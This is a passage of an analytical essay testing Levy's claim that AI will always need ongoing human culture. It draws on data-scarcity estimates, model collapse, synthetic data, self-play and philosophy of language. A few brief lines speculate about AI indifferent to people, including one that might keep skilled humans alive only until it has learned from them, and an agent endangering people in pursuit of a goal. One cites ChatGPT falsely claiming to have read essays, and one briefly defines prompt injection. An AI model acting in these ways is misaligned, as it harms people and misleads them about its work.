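Here d is the fraction of knowledge that goes stale each year, h is the amount people add each year, and a is the amount AIs add. If these stay constant, the stock of knowledge, K, settles at (h + a)/d, where yearly additions equal yearly losses. If d is 5%, h is 1 and a is 99, K settles at 2,000. If people then disappear and h falls to 0, K gradually falls to 1,980, a loss of 1%. A different d would change both totals but not the percentage. If the AIs also add nothing, K halves about every 14 years when d is 5%.

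The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out that people cause much of the staleness. They rewrite software, change laws and bring out new products, all of which makes old knowledge wrong. If people vanished, d would probably fall along with h. Suppose it fell from 5% to 4%. K would then settle at 99/0.04, or 2,475, which is higher than before. AIs might push d back up by changing the world themselves, as Levy expects, but they would then know what had changed.

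People look dispensable in the model partly because of two assumptions. The first is that human and AI additions are interchangeable, which Levy disputes in the argument from diversity. The second is that *a* would stay at 99 without people. If AIs mostly reworked people's recent ideas, their additions would shrink once people stopped producing new ones, and in the extreme case *K* would decline to zero. So we can't conclude much from a small *h* today without knowing whether AIs could keep up their additions with no new ideas from people.

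### How much human text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when AI developers would run short of human writing. They calculated that the indexed web contains around 510 trillion tokens of text, based on the size of Google's index (about 250 billion pages) and the average amount of text per page. Much of that is junk, so they assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which increases the effective supply. After both adjustments, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

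The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while the web was growing by at most 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that if this continued, training sets would match the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. An earlier version of their paper had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed this to a later date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than hand-picked collections, and that repeating data did little harm.

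Newer figures do not suggest that the stock has run out. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, with another 3 to 5 billion pages added every month. Disclosed training sets have grown more slowly than forecast. At the forecast rate of 2.4-fold a year, they would have grown from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to nearly 60 trillion by 2026. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, used about 36 trillion, according to a comparison in *It's All Training* (2026). Trinity Large, a model from Arcee, used 17 trillion.

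OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human data and the statement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says data for the much larger training runs of 2030 may be hard to find, but expects developers to manage by using synthetic data, images, sound and video.

Some kinds of text are already scarce. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, and that Beijing has a plan to build national datasets through 2028. AI companies have also started buying old books in bulk. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are snapping up old books") describes single orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and booksellers whose sales rose fivefold within months.

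The old books weaken Levy's argument. A company that buys a second-hand book wants the text, whose author may have been dead for a century. The shortage of text has so far led developers to search existing human writing more thoroughly, which shows that they value that writing but not that they need people to keep adding to it.

### Model collapse

Developers can also use models to generate training text. This seems risky, because a model trained on another model's output also learns its mistakes and can pass them on to the next model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

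The simplest case of model collapse uses only numbers. A program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, discards them, draws 100 more from the new curve, and repeats. The standard fit measures how far the numbers spread around their own average, which lies closer to them than the true average does. Each fit is therefore slightly too narrow on average, losing 1% of the variance, the usual measure of spread. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. A few runs stay wide and raise that average, so a typical run ends lower, at about 13%. Statisticians can correct the 1% bias, but a typical run still loses nearly two-thirds of its variance because random errors accumulate.

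Values far from the middle of the distribution disappear first. In text, these would be unusual words, minority dialects and facts that few people mention. An AI civilisation that learned only from its own latest writings could lose them too, and could not get them back if it had thrown away the originals.

But it would have to throw the originals away. Suppose instead that we keep all the old numbers, including the first 100, and add 100 new ones in each generation. The new numbers make up a smaller and smaller share of the pool, and the expected loss in generation t is 1/(100t²) of the variance. These losses add up to less than 2%, however long the process runs. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is model collapse inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, a standard statistical model. The error kept growing when they replaced the data in each generation,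 but stayed below a fixed limit when they added each generation's synthetic data to the existing data. They found the same pattern in experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

AI can avoid model collapse without a steady supply of new human writing, as long as it preserves the human writing it already has. Preserving that writing would keep the AI's knowledge of the period it covers from degrading, but would not provide any information about later events.

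### What synthetic data can teach

Developers now produce huge amounts of synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes it as a solution to running out of usable real-world data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared Trinity Large's training data generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web pages, so most of the synthetic data was reworded human writing. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) finds that synthetic code can usefully supplement code from public repositories, particularly for smaller models.

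*It's All Training* goes much further and removes all human text from the training set. Researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Their system turned each passage into about a hundred questions, each with an answer and a chain of reasoning, and they trained models only on this synthetic text. A model with about 600 million parameters, trained on 158 billion tokens, came within 5 percentage points of the similar-sized Qwen3 model on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones. Identical models trained on ordinary web documents or on Wikipedia itself did far worse, even after extra training in how to answer questions.

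Rewriting the record can evidently make it much easier to learn from, but in this case the rewriting added no facts. The researchers asked their largest model about 600 subjects that were in Wikipedia but not among the seeds. It declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the seeds, and when it did answer, its accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable model that had learned from the web declined only 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%.

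The models that wrote the synthetic text had already learned from a great deal of human text and from a frontier model's answers. The experiment therefore shows that once AI has learned from human writing, it can very efficiently pass on parts of what it learned, not that 58,698 articles alone are enough to create a language model.

The same team then adapted a model to telecommunications, using Wikipedia articles and the technical standards that engineers agree on for mobile networks. Its accuracy on a telecoms test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. The model could not have worked out those standards by reasoning alone, because their content depends on what the engineers decided. Laws, prices and the grammar of programming languages also depend on human decisions. An AI operating in a human world has to keep learning what people have decided, but it would not need to if people stopped making such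 decisions.

### Learning from experience

The evidence so far concerns AIs that learn from text. AIs can also learn by acting and seeing what happens, which is how people got much of their culture. The best-known example is DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The result was new when Levy wrote, and he mentions it in an endnote as a possible sign of rapid progress. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself, a method called self-play.

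A year and a half later DeepMind left out the human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random moves and played itself 4.9 million times over three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The team also trained the same kind of network on human games, and it predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played less well. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them for sequences of its own.

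Human culture turned out to be unnecessary in Go, but Go is about as favourable a case as anyone could design. The rules never change, a program can simulate the game perfectly and play it millions of times, and the rules determine the winner at the end of every game.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI more generally should now move from learning from human data to learning from its own experience. They suggest that an AI trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained to reason like people of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that neither could have reached quantum mechanics without making predictions, running experiments and seeing its theories fail. As an example of what experience adds, they cite AlphaProof,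 a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by trying out proofs and having software check them.

*Absolute Zero*, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), tries to do for reasoning what AlphaGo Zero did for Go. A language model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, for example by working out what a program will output or which input would produce a given output. The computer runs the program to check the answer. The model gets no reward for inventing puzzles that it always or never solves, so it learns to set itself puzzles that it can solve only some of the time. Without any puzzles or solutions from people, a model with 7 billion parameters improved by about 10 percentage points on average across a set of coding and mathematics tests.

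The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage. Zhao and colleagues started with a model that had already read an enormous amount of human code and text, and it set its puzzles in a programming language created by humans. Larger starting models also gained more from the procedure than smaller ones. The result seems closer to a well-read student who no longer needs a teacher than to AlphaGo Zero. That difference may not matter much for Levy's question, since he would have to rule out any AI that can keep learning without new human material, even if it first learned from existing material.

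### Who decides what is right?

A computer can check a program's output, but most questions have no such simple check. *R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), shows one way that training without such a check can go wrong. One copy of a model sets mathematical problems and another answers each of them several times. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the system treats the most common answer as correct. The models improved, but the problems also got harder, and over three rounds the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. If that decline continued, the model would eventually be learning many wrong answers from itself.

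When no rule or proof can settle the matter, developers can mainly either carry out the plan or run the experiment, which is reliable but may take years, or ask someone to judge. Silver and Sutton object that a judge who rates a plan before anyone has tried it will reject ideas that are better than the judge can recognise. They prefer to judge a plan by its consequences, including human reactions, such as whether someone who ate a cake found it tasty. An AI that bakes for people will need people to eat the cakes, but only as customers and only while it keeps baking.

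For now, AI laboratories pay many people to demonstrate tasks and judge AI outputs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, though they spend tens of billions on computing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports that data companies have moved from hiring crowds of casual workers to hiring qualified experts. It also mentions Project Mercury, in which OpenAI reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI paid them $150 an hour.

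Companies with money to hire experts cannot always find enough of them. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated environments where AI systems practise tasks. One trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. McIntyre told Transformer that his company needs specialists in such attacks, but there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He said that if the company tries to go too fast, it will "just produce slop".

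The payments are the clearest evidence in Levy's favour so far, because laboratories are paying living people for something they cannot get from the record or make themselves. Prompt injection is a very young subject, so some of these specialists are creating new culture. But most of the market seems to be for skills that people already have and never wrote down. The banker who builds a model for OpenAI is recording an existing skill, which OpenAI does not have to buy again. Demand could therefore end eventually, though it could last for many years.

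### Past the human level

Forethought considers what happens when AI runs out of such skills to copy. It calls the best data that anyone could easily get from human experts, or from things they have built, the "human-quality ceiling". Below the ceiling, a developer can improve its data by filtering out bad text or hiring better experts. Once the data reaches the ceiling, there are no better experts to hire, so AIs would have to build harder tasks than any in the record and use a lot of computing time to work out demonstrations better than any they had seen. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

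According to Forethought, AI also depends on people to write about new ideas. Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. The original paper alone would not have been nearly enough, because models need many more examples than people do to learn a new idea. When an AI invents something as important as the transformer, none of this material will exist yet. The AI might even become worse at AI research for a while, because it would understand its own invention less well than the human one it replaced. It could write the material itself, but that would take time and computing power. Forethought adds that purely synthetic training data often still does worse than a mixture that includes some human data.

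These points suggest that people supply both discoveries and repeated explanations of one another's discoveries, each in slightly different words. This repetition is very useful to a machine that learns slowly, and it is also largely how a new idea becomes part of a culture.

Forethought nevertheless expects the delay to be modest, and would be surprised if data problems made a software-driven intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. Its main argument is that going beyond human level makes every later step harder by about the same amount. If each step would have taken less time than the one before, and all of them now take 50% longer, progress still speeds up. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the slowdown stays the same size. Checking might get harder as AI's ideas get further from anything people have tested, and then the slowdown would grow. The falling accuracy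 in *R-Zero* is a small example of this, although a better checker might have prevented it.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more doubtful. He told Transformer that AI research depends on skills people learn by doing, such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and sensing which ideas are worth pursuing. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, months of recording would only be the beginning. Forethought is more hopeful about recording, at least once AI has become better at learning. A thousand people wearing cameras for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in a job, which Forethought thinks could be enough.

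Both sides mostly disagree about how long AI will need people. Transformer reports that the dispute is over whether the breakthroughs will come quickly or take perhaps five or twenty years. The difference matters a great deal to anyone living through it, but Levy's argument works only if AI will always need people.

### The discoveries of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, cannot be zero. Another manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI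 says results without these proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to look at the manuscripts.

The Lean proofs are hard to dismiss, because if the computer accepts a proof and the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, the theorem is true no matter who or what found it. The model did take the problems, the definitions and many of the methods from the record. But the Hodge conjecture dates from the middle of the last century, and an AI could work on it even if nobody were alive now. In the toy model, a is clearly above zero for mathematics. Still, mathematics is nearly as favourable to AI as Go, because old knowledge never goes out of date and a computer can check the answers.

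The evidence from biology is less favourable and less clear. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic credited its model Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then published a different account from a research group in Copenhagen, which said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

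If the Copenhagen group is right, this is a good example of an AI drawing on continuing human culture. Claude could not have worked out the findings from old journals, because they came from years of recent work and reached Claude through its users. Claude may still have contributed something important, but outsiders cannot tell how much without a detailed record of who suggested what. The dispute also shows why a list of AI discoveries is a poor measure of independence, since people announcing a discovery name the last contributor more reliably than earlier ones.

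### The culture overhang

The 2026 discoveries are relevant to the "culture overhang", a hypothesis about where AI's progress will lead. People have spent thousands of years shaping their culture into forms that human minds can easily learn, pass on and combine. If AI learns in a broadly similar way, it can absorb this culture and reach the human level quickly. Beyond that level, nobody has prepared the material, so AI has to progress slowly, as people did. On this view, the rapid progress of recent years was partly catching up, and people might find it surprisingly easy to keep pace with what follows.

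Research on simultaneous discovery makes the hypothesis more precise. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) points out that people often make the same discovery independently at nearly the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Bell and Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day. Guilbeault and his colleagues think that the culture of a period puts certain discoveries within reach of anyone who explores related ideas. If so, an AI that has read everything should be able to make many discoveries that were within reach but that nobody has made yet.

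The 722 manuscripts are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they might seem, because the hypothesis predicts a burst of results just past the human frontier, and a few hundred theorems arriving at once could be that burst. If at least some of the Lean proofs settle questions that were open, the manuscripts do refute an extreme version of the hypothesis, on which AI could never go beyond the human frontier. Go programs had already refuted that version for one game.

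AlphaGo Zero doesn't settle the question either. It far surpassed human play, but it never learned from human games, so it had no overhang to use up. The hypothesis is about systems that improve quickly because they learn from human culture, as language models do.

Better evidence would come from whether AI can keep building on its own results. If later theorems build on methods that only AIs have developed, and keep coming at the same rate, the overhang cannot explain much of the progress. Researchers could also run a historical test using models trained on the writings of one period, which Guilbeault and colleagues propose as a way to see whether the discoveries of the next period then lie closer than they otherwise would. Researchers could give such a model tools to run calculations and experiments, withhold everything people wrote afterwards, and count how many years' worth of discoveries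 it made before it slowed down.

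## Do language and tacit skill tie AI to human society?

An AI that made discoveries without any new human writing would still have to state them in some language, and today's models use languages that people made. Their knowledge of baking, surgery or laboratory work also comes mostly from human writing. Some philosophers and sociologists think that words and skills belong to communities in a way that text cannot capture. If they are right, AI might be tied to human society even after it stopped needing human data.

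### Elms and beeches

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people who use the words "elm" and "beech" can't tell the trees apart. If one of them points at an elm and says, "That's a beech," she is wrong, because "beech" refers to beeches even when she says it. Yet nothing in her mind connects the word to beeches rather than elms. Putnam argued that she defers to people who know trees, so her word refers to whatever they apply it to. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, including the community that uses the word and the history of its use.

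Putnam's other famous example doesn't involve experts. It describes a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he calls XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Even so, the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on the other planet, because those were the liquids the two communities had been talking about.

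In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply externalism to AI using the example of Luke, a logic student. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly says that Peano, rather than Kurt Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Reading that one mistaken sentence was enough for Luke to use the name to refer to Peano. By contrast, ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything about anyone.

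A language model that is trained on Luke's sentence and repeats it seems more like Luke than like the ants. Sceptics object that a model has access only to strings of symbols, and that nobody can work out what symbols stand for from the symbols alone. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history that leads back to Peano, and that this history counts whether or not the model can trace it, just as it counts for Luke, who couldn't trace it either. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think this depends on whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name, and perhaps on whether it implicitly intends to use words as that community does.

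Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also start from externalism, but they think philosophers built the standard versions around human speakers and need to remove the human-specific parts first. In their adaptation, an AI system's training can connect its terms to the world. Their concern is practical, since a bank that lets a program judge creditworthiness assumes that the program's output is about creditworthiness, and a hospital makes the same assumption about cancer.

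### The case that models' words do not refer

The opposing view starts from the speaker's intentions. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, to mean something is to intend to affect an audience's state of mind, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. David Kaplan thought that intentions even settle which word someone has used. In "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", "racket" could be the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment, depending on which one the speaker intended. On Kaplan's view, a speaker with no intentions would not have produced a word.

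*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) explains why chatbots seem to lack such intentions. Developers train a chatbot to produce text that human raters tend to prefer, and the scoring applies to the text, not to the message it conveys. The system might favour answers that begin with "yes", whatever comes after. In the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and her colleagues had drawn the sceptical conclusion that readers supply the meaning themselves and then mistake it for something in the text.

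Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions, but they deny that words need them to have meaning. They describe a doctor who points at a hospital room, looks at his watch and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The public meaning of the doctor's words differed from what he had in mind. If words had to match an intention to have meaning, he would have given no instruction.

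One argument is that critics of chatbots rely on the output having meaning. For example, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of essays it had never opened. Critics can call that statement false only if they accept that it meant something.

This seems the stronger position. If the conventions of a community give words their meaning, and the community is human, then AI gets its meanings from people. But this supports Levy's argument only if AI would have to keep getting them from people.

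### Photocopies and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that much of what language models write has borrowed meaning, even when the sentences are new. They give the example of a faulty photocopier that copies a page of a biography by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, but only because the biographer's original word did.

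If a program picked single words at random from human writing, each word would still refer to something, as a photocopied word does. But the string would not mean anything, even if it happened to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564." A language model does better because it responds to whether its training text makes sense, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. On this view, that sensitivity joins the borrowed words into a meaningful sentence.

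But models also seem to make up names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died on the scaffold when the Terror ended. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, but presumably no human writer had ever used it for him, so the model can't have copied the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the raters, the developers, the user or the reader, and have doubts about all four.

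A simpler explanation is that the model *intended* the name to stand for Robespierre. Whether it did depends on what intentions are. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald think anyone who gives this theory some credence should take the invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. Someone who thinks intentions require consciousness can reasonably remain unconvinced.

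### Skill that nobody wrote down

In an endnote, Levy points out that the AIs in his unchanging world could learn all of human culture by reading only if it consisted entirely of knowledge *that* something is so, such as that bread needs yeast. But people also know *how* to do things, such as judging by touch when dough is ready. Jason Stanley says that knowing how is just a kind of knowing that. Levy disagrees, because he thinks some skill takes a bodily form that no set of facts can replace.

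In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found no one who had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful builder had been in contact with people who had already made one work, and those people often did not know which details mattered.

If an AI needed this kind of knowledge, preserving the written record would not be enough. Levy adds, however, that an AI with a suitable body could acquire the skill. It could learn from human teachers, as the laser builders did, and they would supply what it could not learn by reading. Once it had learned the skill, it would no longer need them, and the skill could be passed to other AIs by copying software, which is easier than training apprentices.

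The AI might also learn by practice. Somebody built the first laser of this kind without a teacher, so it may be possible to rediscover a skill that nobody can write down. But rediscovery can fail, as it did for the Polar Inuit, who remembered kayaks but could not rebuild them. A large population of robots could make far more attempts than a small band of hunters, though some materials and experiments can't be hurried. A robot would have to work out part of its technique for itself anyway, because a baker's feel for dough depends on having human hands.

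Bodies may also matter to language. In an interview with Manfred Eppe, the AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer argues that many word meanings relate what a body can do to the effects it can have (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*). He thinks a system without a humanlike body would find it very hard to understand language as people do. But he rejects the idea that all intelligence needs a body, or that a single scale can measure every kind of intelligence. Ants, for example, cope with extreme climates and chemical environments that people could not. Similarly, an AI could fail to fully understand the word "heavy" and still correctly calculate what a crane can lift.

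### Living among the speakers

Collins thinks the hardest skills for a machine are social rather than bodily. A robot can learn the bodily skill of balancing on a bicycle, but riding through traffic also requires knowing what local drivers expect of cyclists, which varies by place and changes over time. He argues that language depends on the same kind of social knowledge. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that no computer would be fluent in a human language unless it was fully embedded in human society.

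He reasons that language keeps changing, and no rulebook tells speakers how to extend it to new situations. People know how to do this because they live among others who do the same and react to mistakes. A machine outside the society could at best learn the language as it used to be.

Collins's own career suggests that much of this immersion need not be physical. He spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and learned to discuss their field fluently by talking with them, without doing the research himself. When he and a physicist answered the same written questions about the field, most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell which set was his. By the same reasoning, a machine might learn a great deal through conversation without having a body or a job.

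A model that has stopped training and can't search fits Collins's description of an outsider. But search and retraining expose current systems to recent usage, and a model can use a new word correctly right after a user explains it.

Collins could say that all this supports him, because models became fluent once developers connected them to society in these ways. But this connection is much more limited than living among people. A model has no neighbours and no reputation to lose, and a conversation usually doesn't change its parameters. If such a limited connection is enough, fluency requires contact with speakers but not living among them.

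A model may not be able to learn every social meaning from text. In *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026), the cultural evolution researcher Fredrik Jansson uses ripped jeans to show how meaning depends on context. The same tear can suggest poverty, punk rebellion or fashion, depending on who is wearing the jeans and where. People write about jeans a great deal, so a model can keep up with them, but hardly anyone writes about how a particular office uses a particular joke. A fair test of Collins's claim would be to choose a group whose slang and habits had changed within the past month, and have its members question a model with search, a model without it, and a human newcomer. If the newcomer did much better than the model with search after a few weeks in the group, that would be evidence that being there matters.

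Whatever the result, Collins has identified a dependence of supply, in this case on the current habits of living speakers. Oudeyer makes the same point when he says that a machine "aimed to be 'intelligent' in the human world" would have to deal with a fast-changing social environment. An AI that teaches children or negotiates contracts has to know how people speak and behave now. (People also pick up habits of speech from AI, so the AI may partly be keeping up with itself.)

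But as with laws and prices, the AI has to keep up only while it deals with people. If there were no French speakers left, a French interpreter would lose her work, but she would not become worse at chess or carpentry. An AI that valued its work with people would have a reason to protect them, but Levy's argument is meant to hold even for an AI that is indifferent to people.

### Like print, or like a rival?

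If large models are cultural and social technologies, they can be neither partners nor rivals to people. Farrell and colleagues, who hold this view, compare models with markets. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want, and a shopper can use it without understanding how anyone makes the product. Prices leave a lot out, as do language models' summaries of human writing, but they still help people to coordinate. A price is not an agent, and in their view neither is a model. They call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit", and argue that people mistake models for agents because they find it hard to think about large social systems in any other way.

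The comparison suggests that AI depends unusually strongly on continuing human culture, because prices stop carrying information soon after people stop trading. Farrell and his colleagues also argue that imitation would have no point without innovation, and that innovation comes from beings that act on the world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. They add that writers and publishers need each other but would each gain from paying the other less, and that a company that can process all available writing at once may take too much of the benefit. Local newspapers have already suffered from cheap digital distribution. AI owners therefore have a reason to keep human writers in business, even if each would prefer that somebody else paid the writers.

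This account suits a model that only answers questions about what people have written. It fits less well when developers give a model tools and a goal and leave it to work for hours. Such a system might read a bug report, search the code, write a fix, run the tests, see them fail and try something else. Reinforcement learning also rewards the system for fixes that work, whether or not they resemble anything in the training text. The system acts, observes the result and changes its approach, which covers much of what Farrell and his colleagues say distinguishes agents. Their comparison of models to library catalogues doesn't explain this behaviour well, although a person still chose the goal.

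In March 2025, Farrell and his colleagues still described artificial agents as hypothetical and very far from human abilities. That part of their case has since weakened. Stone and Stojnić lend their caution some support by arguing that extra tools and reasoning steps constrain a system's choices, while the same learned preferences still select the output, so the additions don't show that the system intends to communicate. But an AI could pursue a goal, and endanger people who get in its way, without intending to communicate.

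Underwood's *A more interesting upside of AI* offers a version of this view that depends less on what models can do. He imagines someone automating the panels that decide which research a science agency should fund. The automated system would develop blind spots and eventually need outside criticism. Another AI could provide it, but only if someone independent built or controlled that AI. He writes that an important decision needs "legal persons who can't edit or delete each other arguing over it", and he doubts that societies will grant legal personhood to software that anyone can copy with two keystrokes. People would therefore have a reason to keep humans involved however clever AI became, but an AI would have that reason only if it cared about finding its own mistakes.

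### A million agents and no people

Suppose all humans vanish tonight and leave behind a million AI agents with the whole human record, working robots and enough power. The agents keep using English among themselves. Would their words still refer to anything, would the meanings drift, and would the agents lose anything they need?

On the externalist accounts, most of the words would still refer to things after everyone had gone. The history that connects "elm" to elms has already happened, and the trees would still be there. Putnam's experts would be gone, but an agent that could sequence a tree's DNA could do their job. "Mortgage" would still refer to mortgages, just as "Roman consul" still refers to consuls although no Roman is left to appoint one. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier would also still produce meaningful copies.

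The agents' words would probably keep their reference even if the agents had belonged only to a human speech community and that community disappeared. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. They think most people would count him as part of the speech community once he could use the screen well. If everyone outside then died and Izzy went on typing about Peano, it is hard to believe that his sentences would become meaningless when the last person died, since nothing about him or Peano would have changed.

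New words are a harder case. Suppose the agents discover a particle and name it. No human has ever used the name, so it can't inherit its reference from human use. If the agents have beliefs and intentions, they can presumably name things themselves, as people do. If they don't, the name may refer to nothing, but the agents also don't want anything, so they can't have a reason to want people back. So it is hard to find an agent that needs people to give its words meaning and could also act on that need.

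The meanings would probably drift, some more than others. "Copper" would still refer to copper, but "polite" would no longer have people's feelings to refer to, and might come to describe messages that waste little of another agent's computing time. One change can also set off others. Jansson describes how a long vowel in Middle English moved into its neighbour's space and disturbed the whole system, which is partly why English spelling matches pronunciation so poorly.

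Drift in the agents' language would do them little harm in itself, since English speakers today manage well without speaking like Chaucer. It would matter if it led the agents to misread old texts, for example by misunderstanding "a moderate oven" in a recipe. They could guard against this by keeping an unaltered copy of a present-day model to consult about present-day English. The copy's grasp of English would be no better than the model's is now, but it would not drift. Human communities have never had a comparable way to check their own past speech. The agents may or may not be able to develop stable conventions of their own, but they wouldn't need living people to remember the old ones.

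The agents would lose some things that affect what they could do. Skills that nobody had recorded or taught to a machine would disappear, and some might take decades to recover. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to keep skilled people alive until it had learned from them, but that reason would weaken with every skill it learned. The agents would also lose future human discoveries, which would matter only if they could not make comparable discoveries themselves.

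The million agents would also lose their outside critics. If they were all copies of one model, they would probably share the same blind spots, and a million reviews might find no more errors than one review would. If different people had built them in different ways, and no agent could alter or delete the others, they would come much closer to what Underwood asks for, even with no humans among them.

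## Can AI systems build a culture of their own?

The million agents would inherit the human record, but they would have to keep improving on one another's work to go beyond it. Levy grants that AIs could do this, perhaps better than people, by testing variants in simulation and adjusting how faithfully they copy. If he is right, AIs would need people only for whatever their own culture lacked.

### What a ratchet needs

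*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard framework from research on cultural evolution, which has three parts. Variation means that a population contains different ideas and practices. Transmission passes them from one individual to another, and selection makes some of them more common, for instance because they are useful or popular. The paper mostly discusses how machines change human culture, but a population of machines would need the same three things to build a culture. A ratchet also needs retention, because a population that loses its improvements has to make them again.

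In principle, AI could easily supply variation. Thomas Edison tested more than 6,000 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and a program with a good simulation could test millions. Machines can also try things that people would not. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was so unusual that the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it.

Transmission and retention look easier still, since agents can copy files exactly and the files remain after their owners are gone. But a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that a population of such models therefore has to keep its new knowledge outside the models, in notes, programs or other lasting objects.

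Selection is harder, because it requires a way to tell which variants are better, and the answers to most questions can't be checked quickly. The requirements can also conflict. Exact copying preserves an improvement, but if every agent copies the same thing, there are no variants left to select from.

A population of agents can therefore change without a ratchet effect. Agents form a convention when they agree on something that could just as well have been different, such as which side of the road to drive on. Their culture drifts when it changes without getting better. It accumulates only if later agents do better because they build on what earlier agents found.

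### Agents that had never read anything

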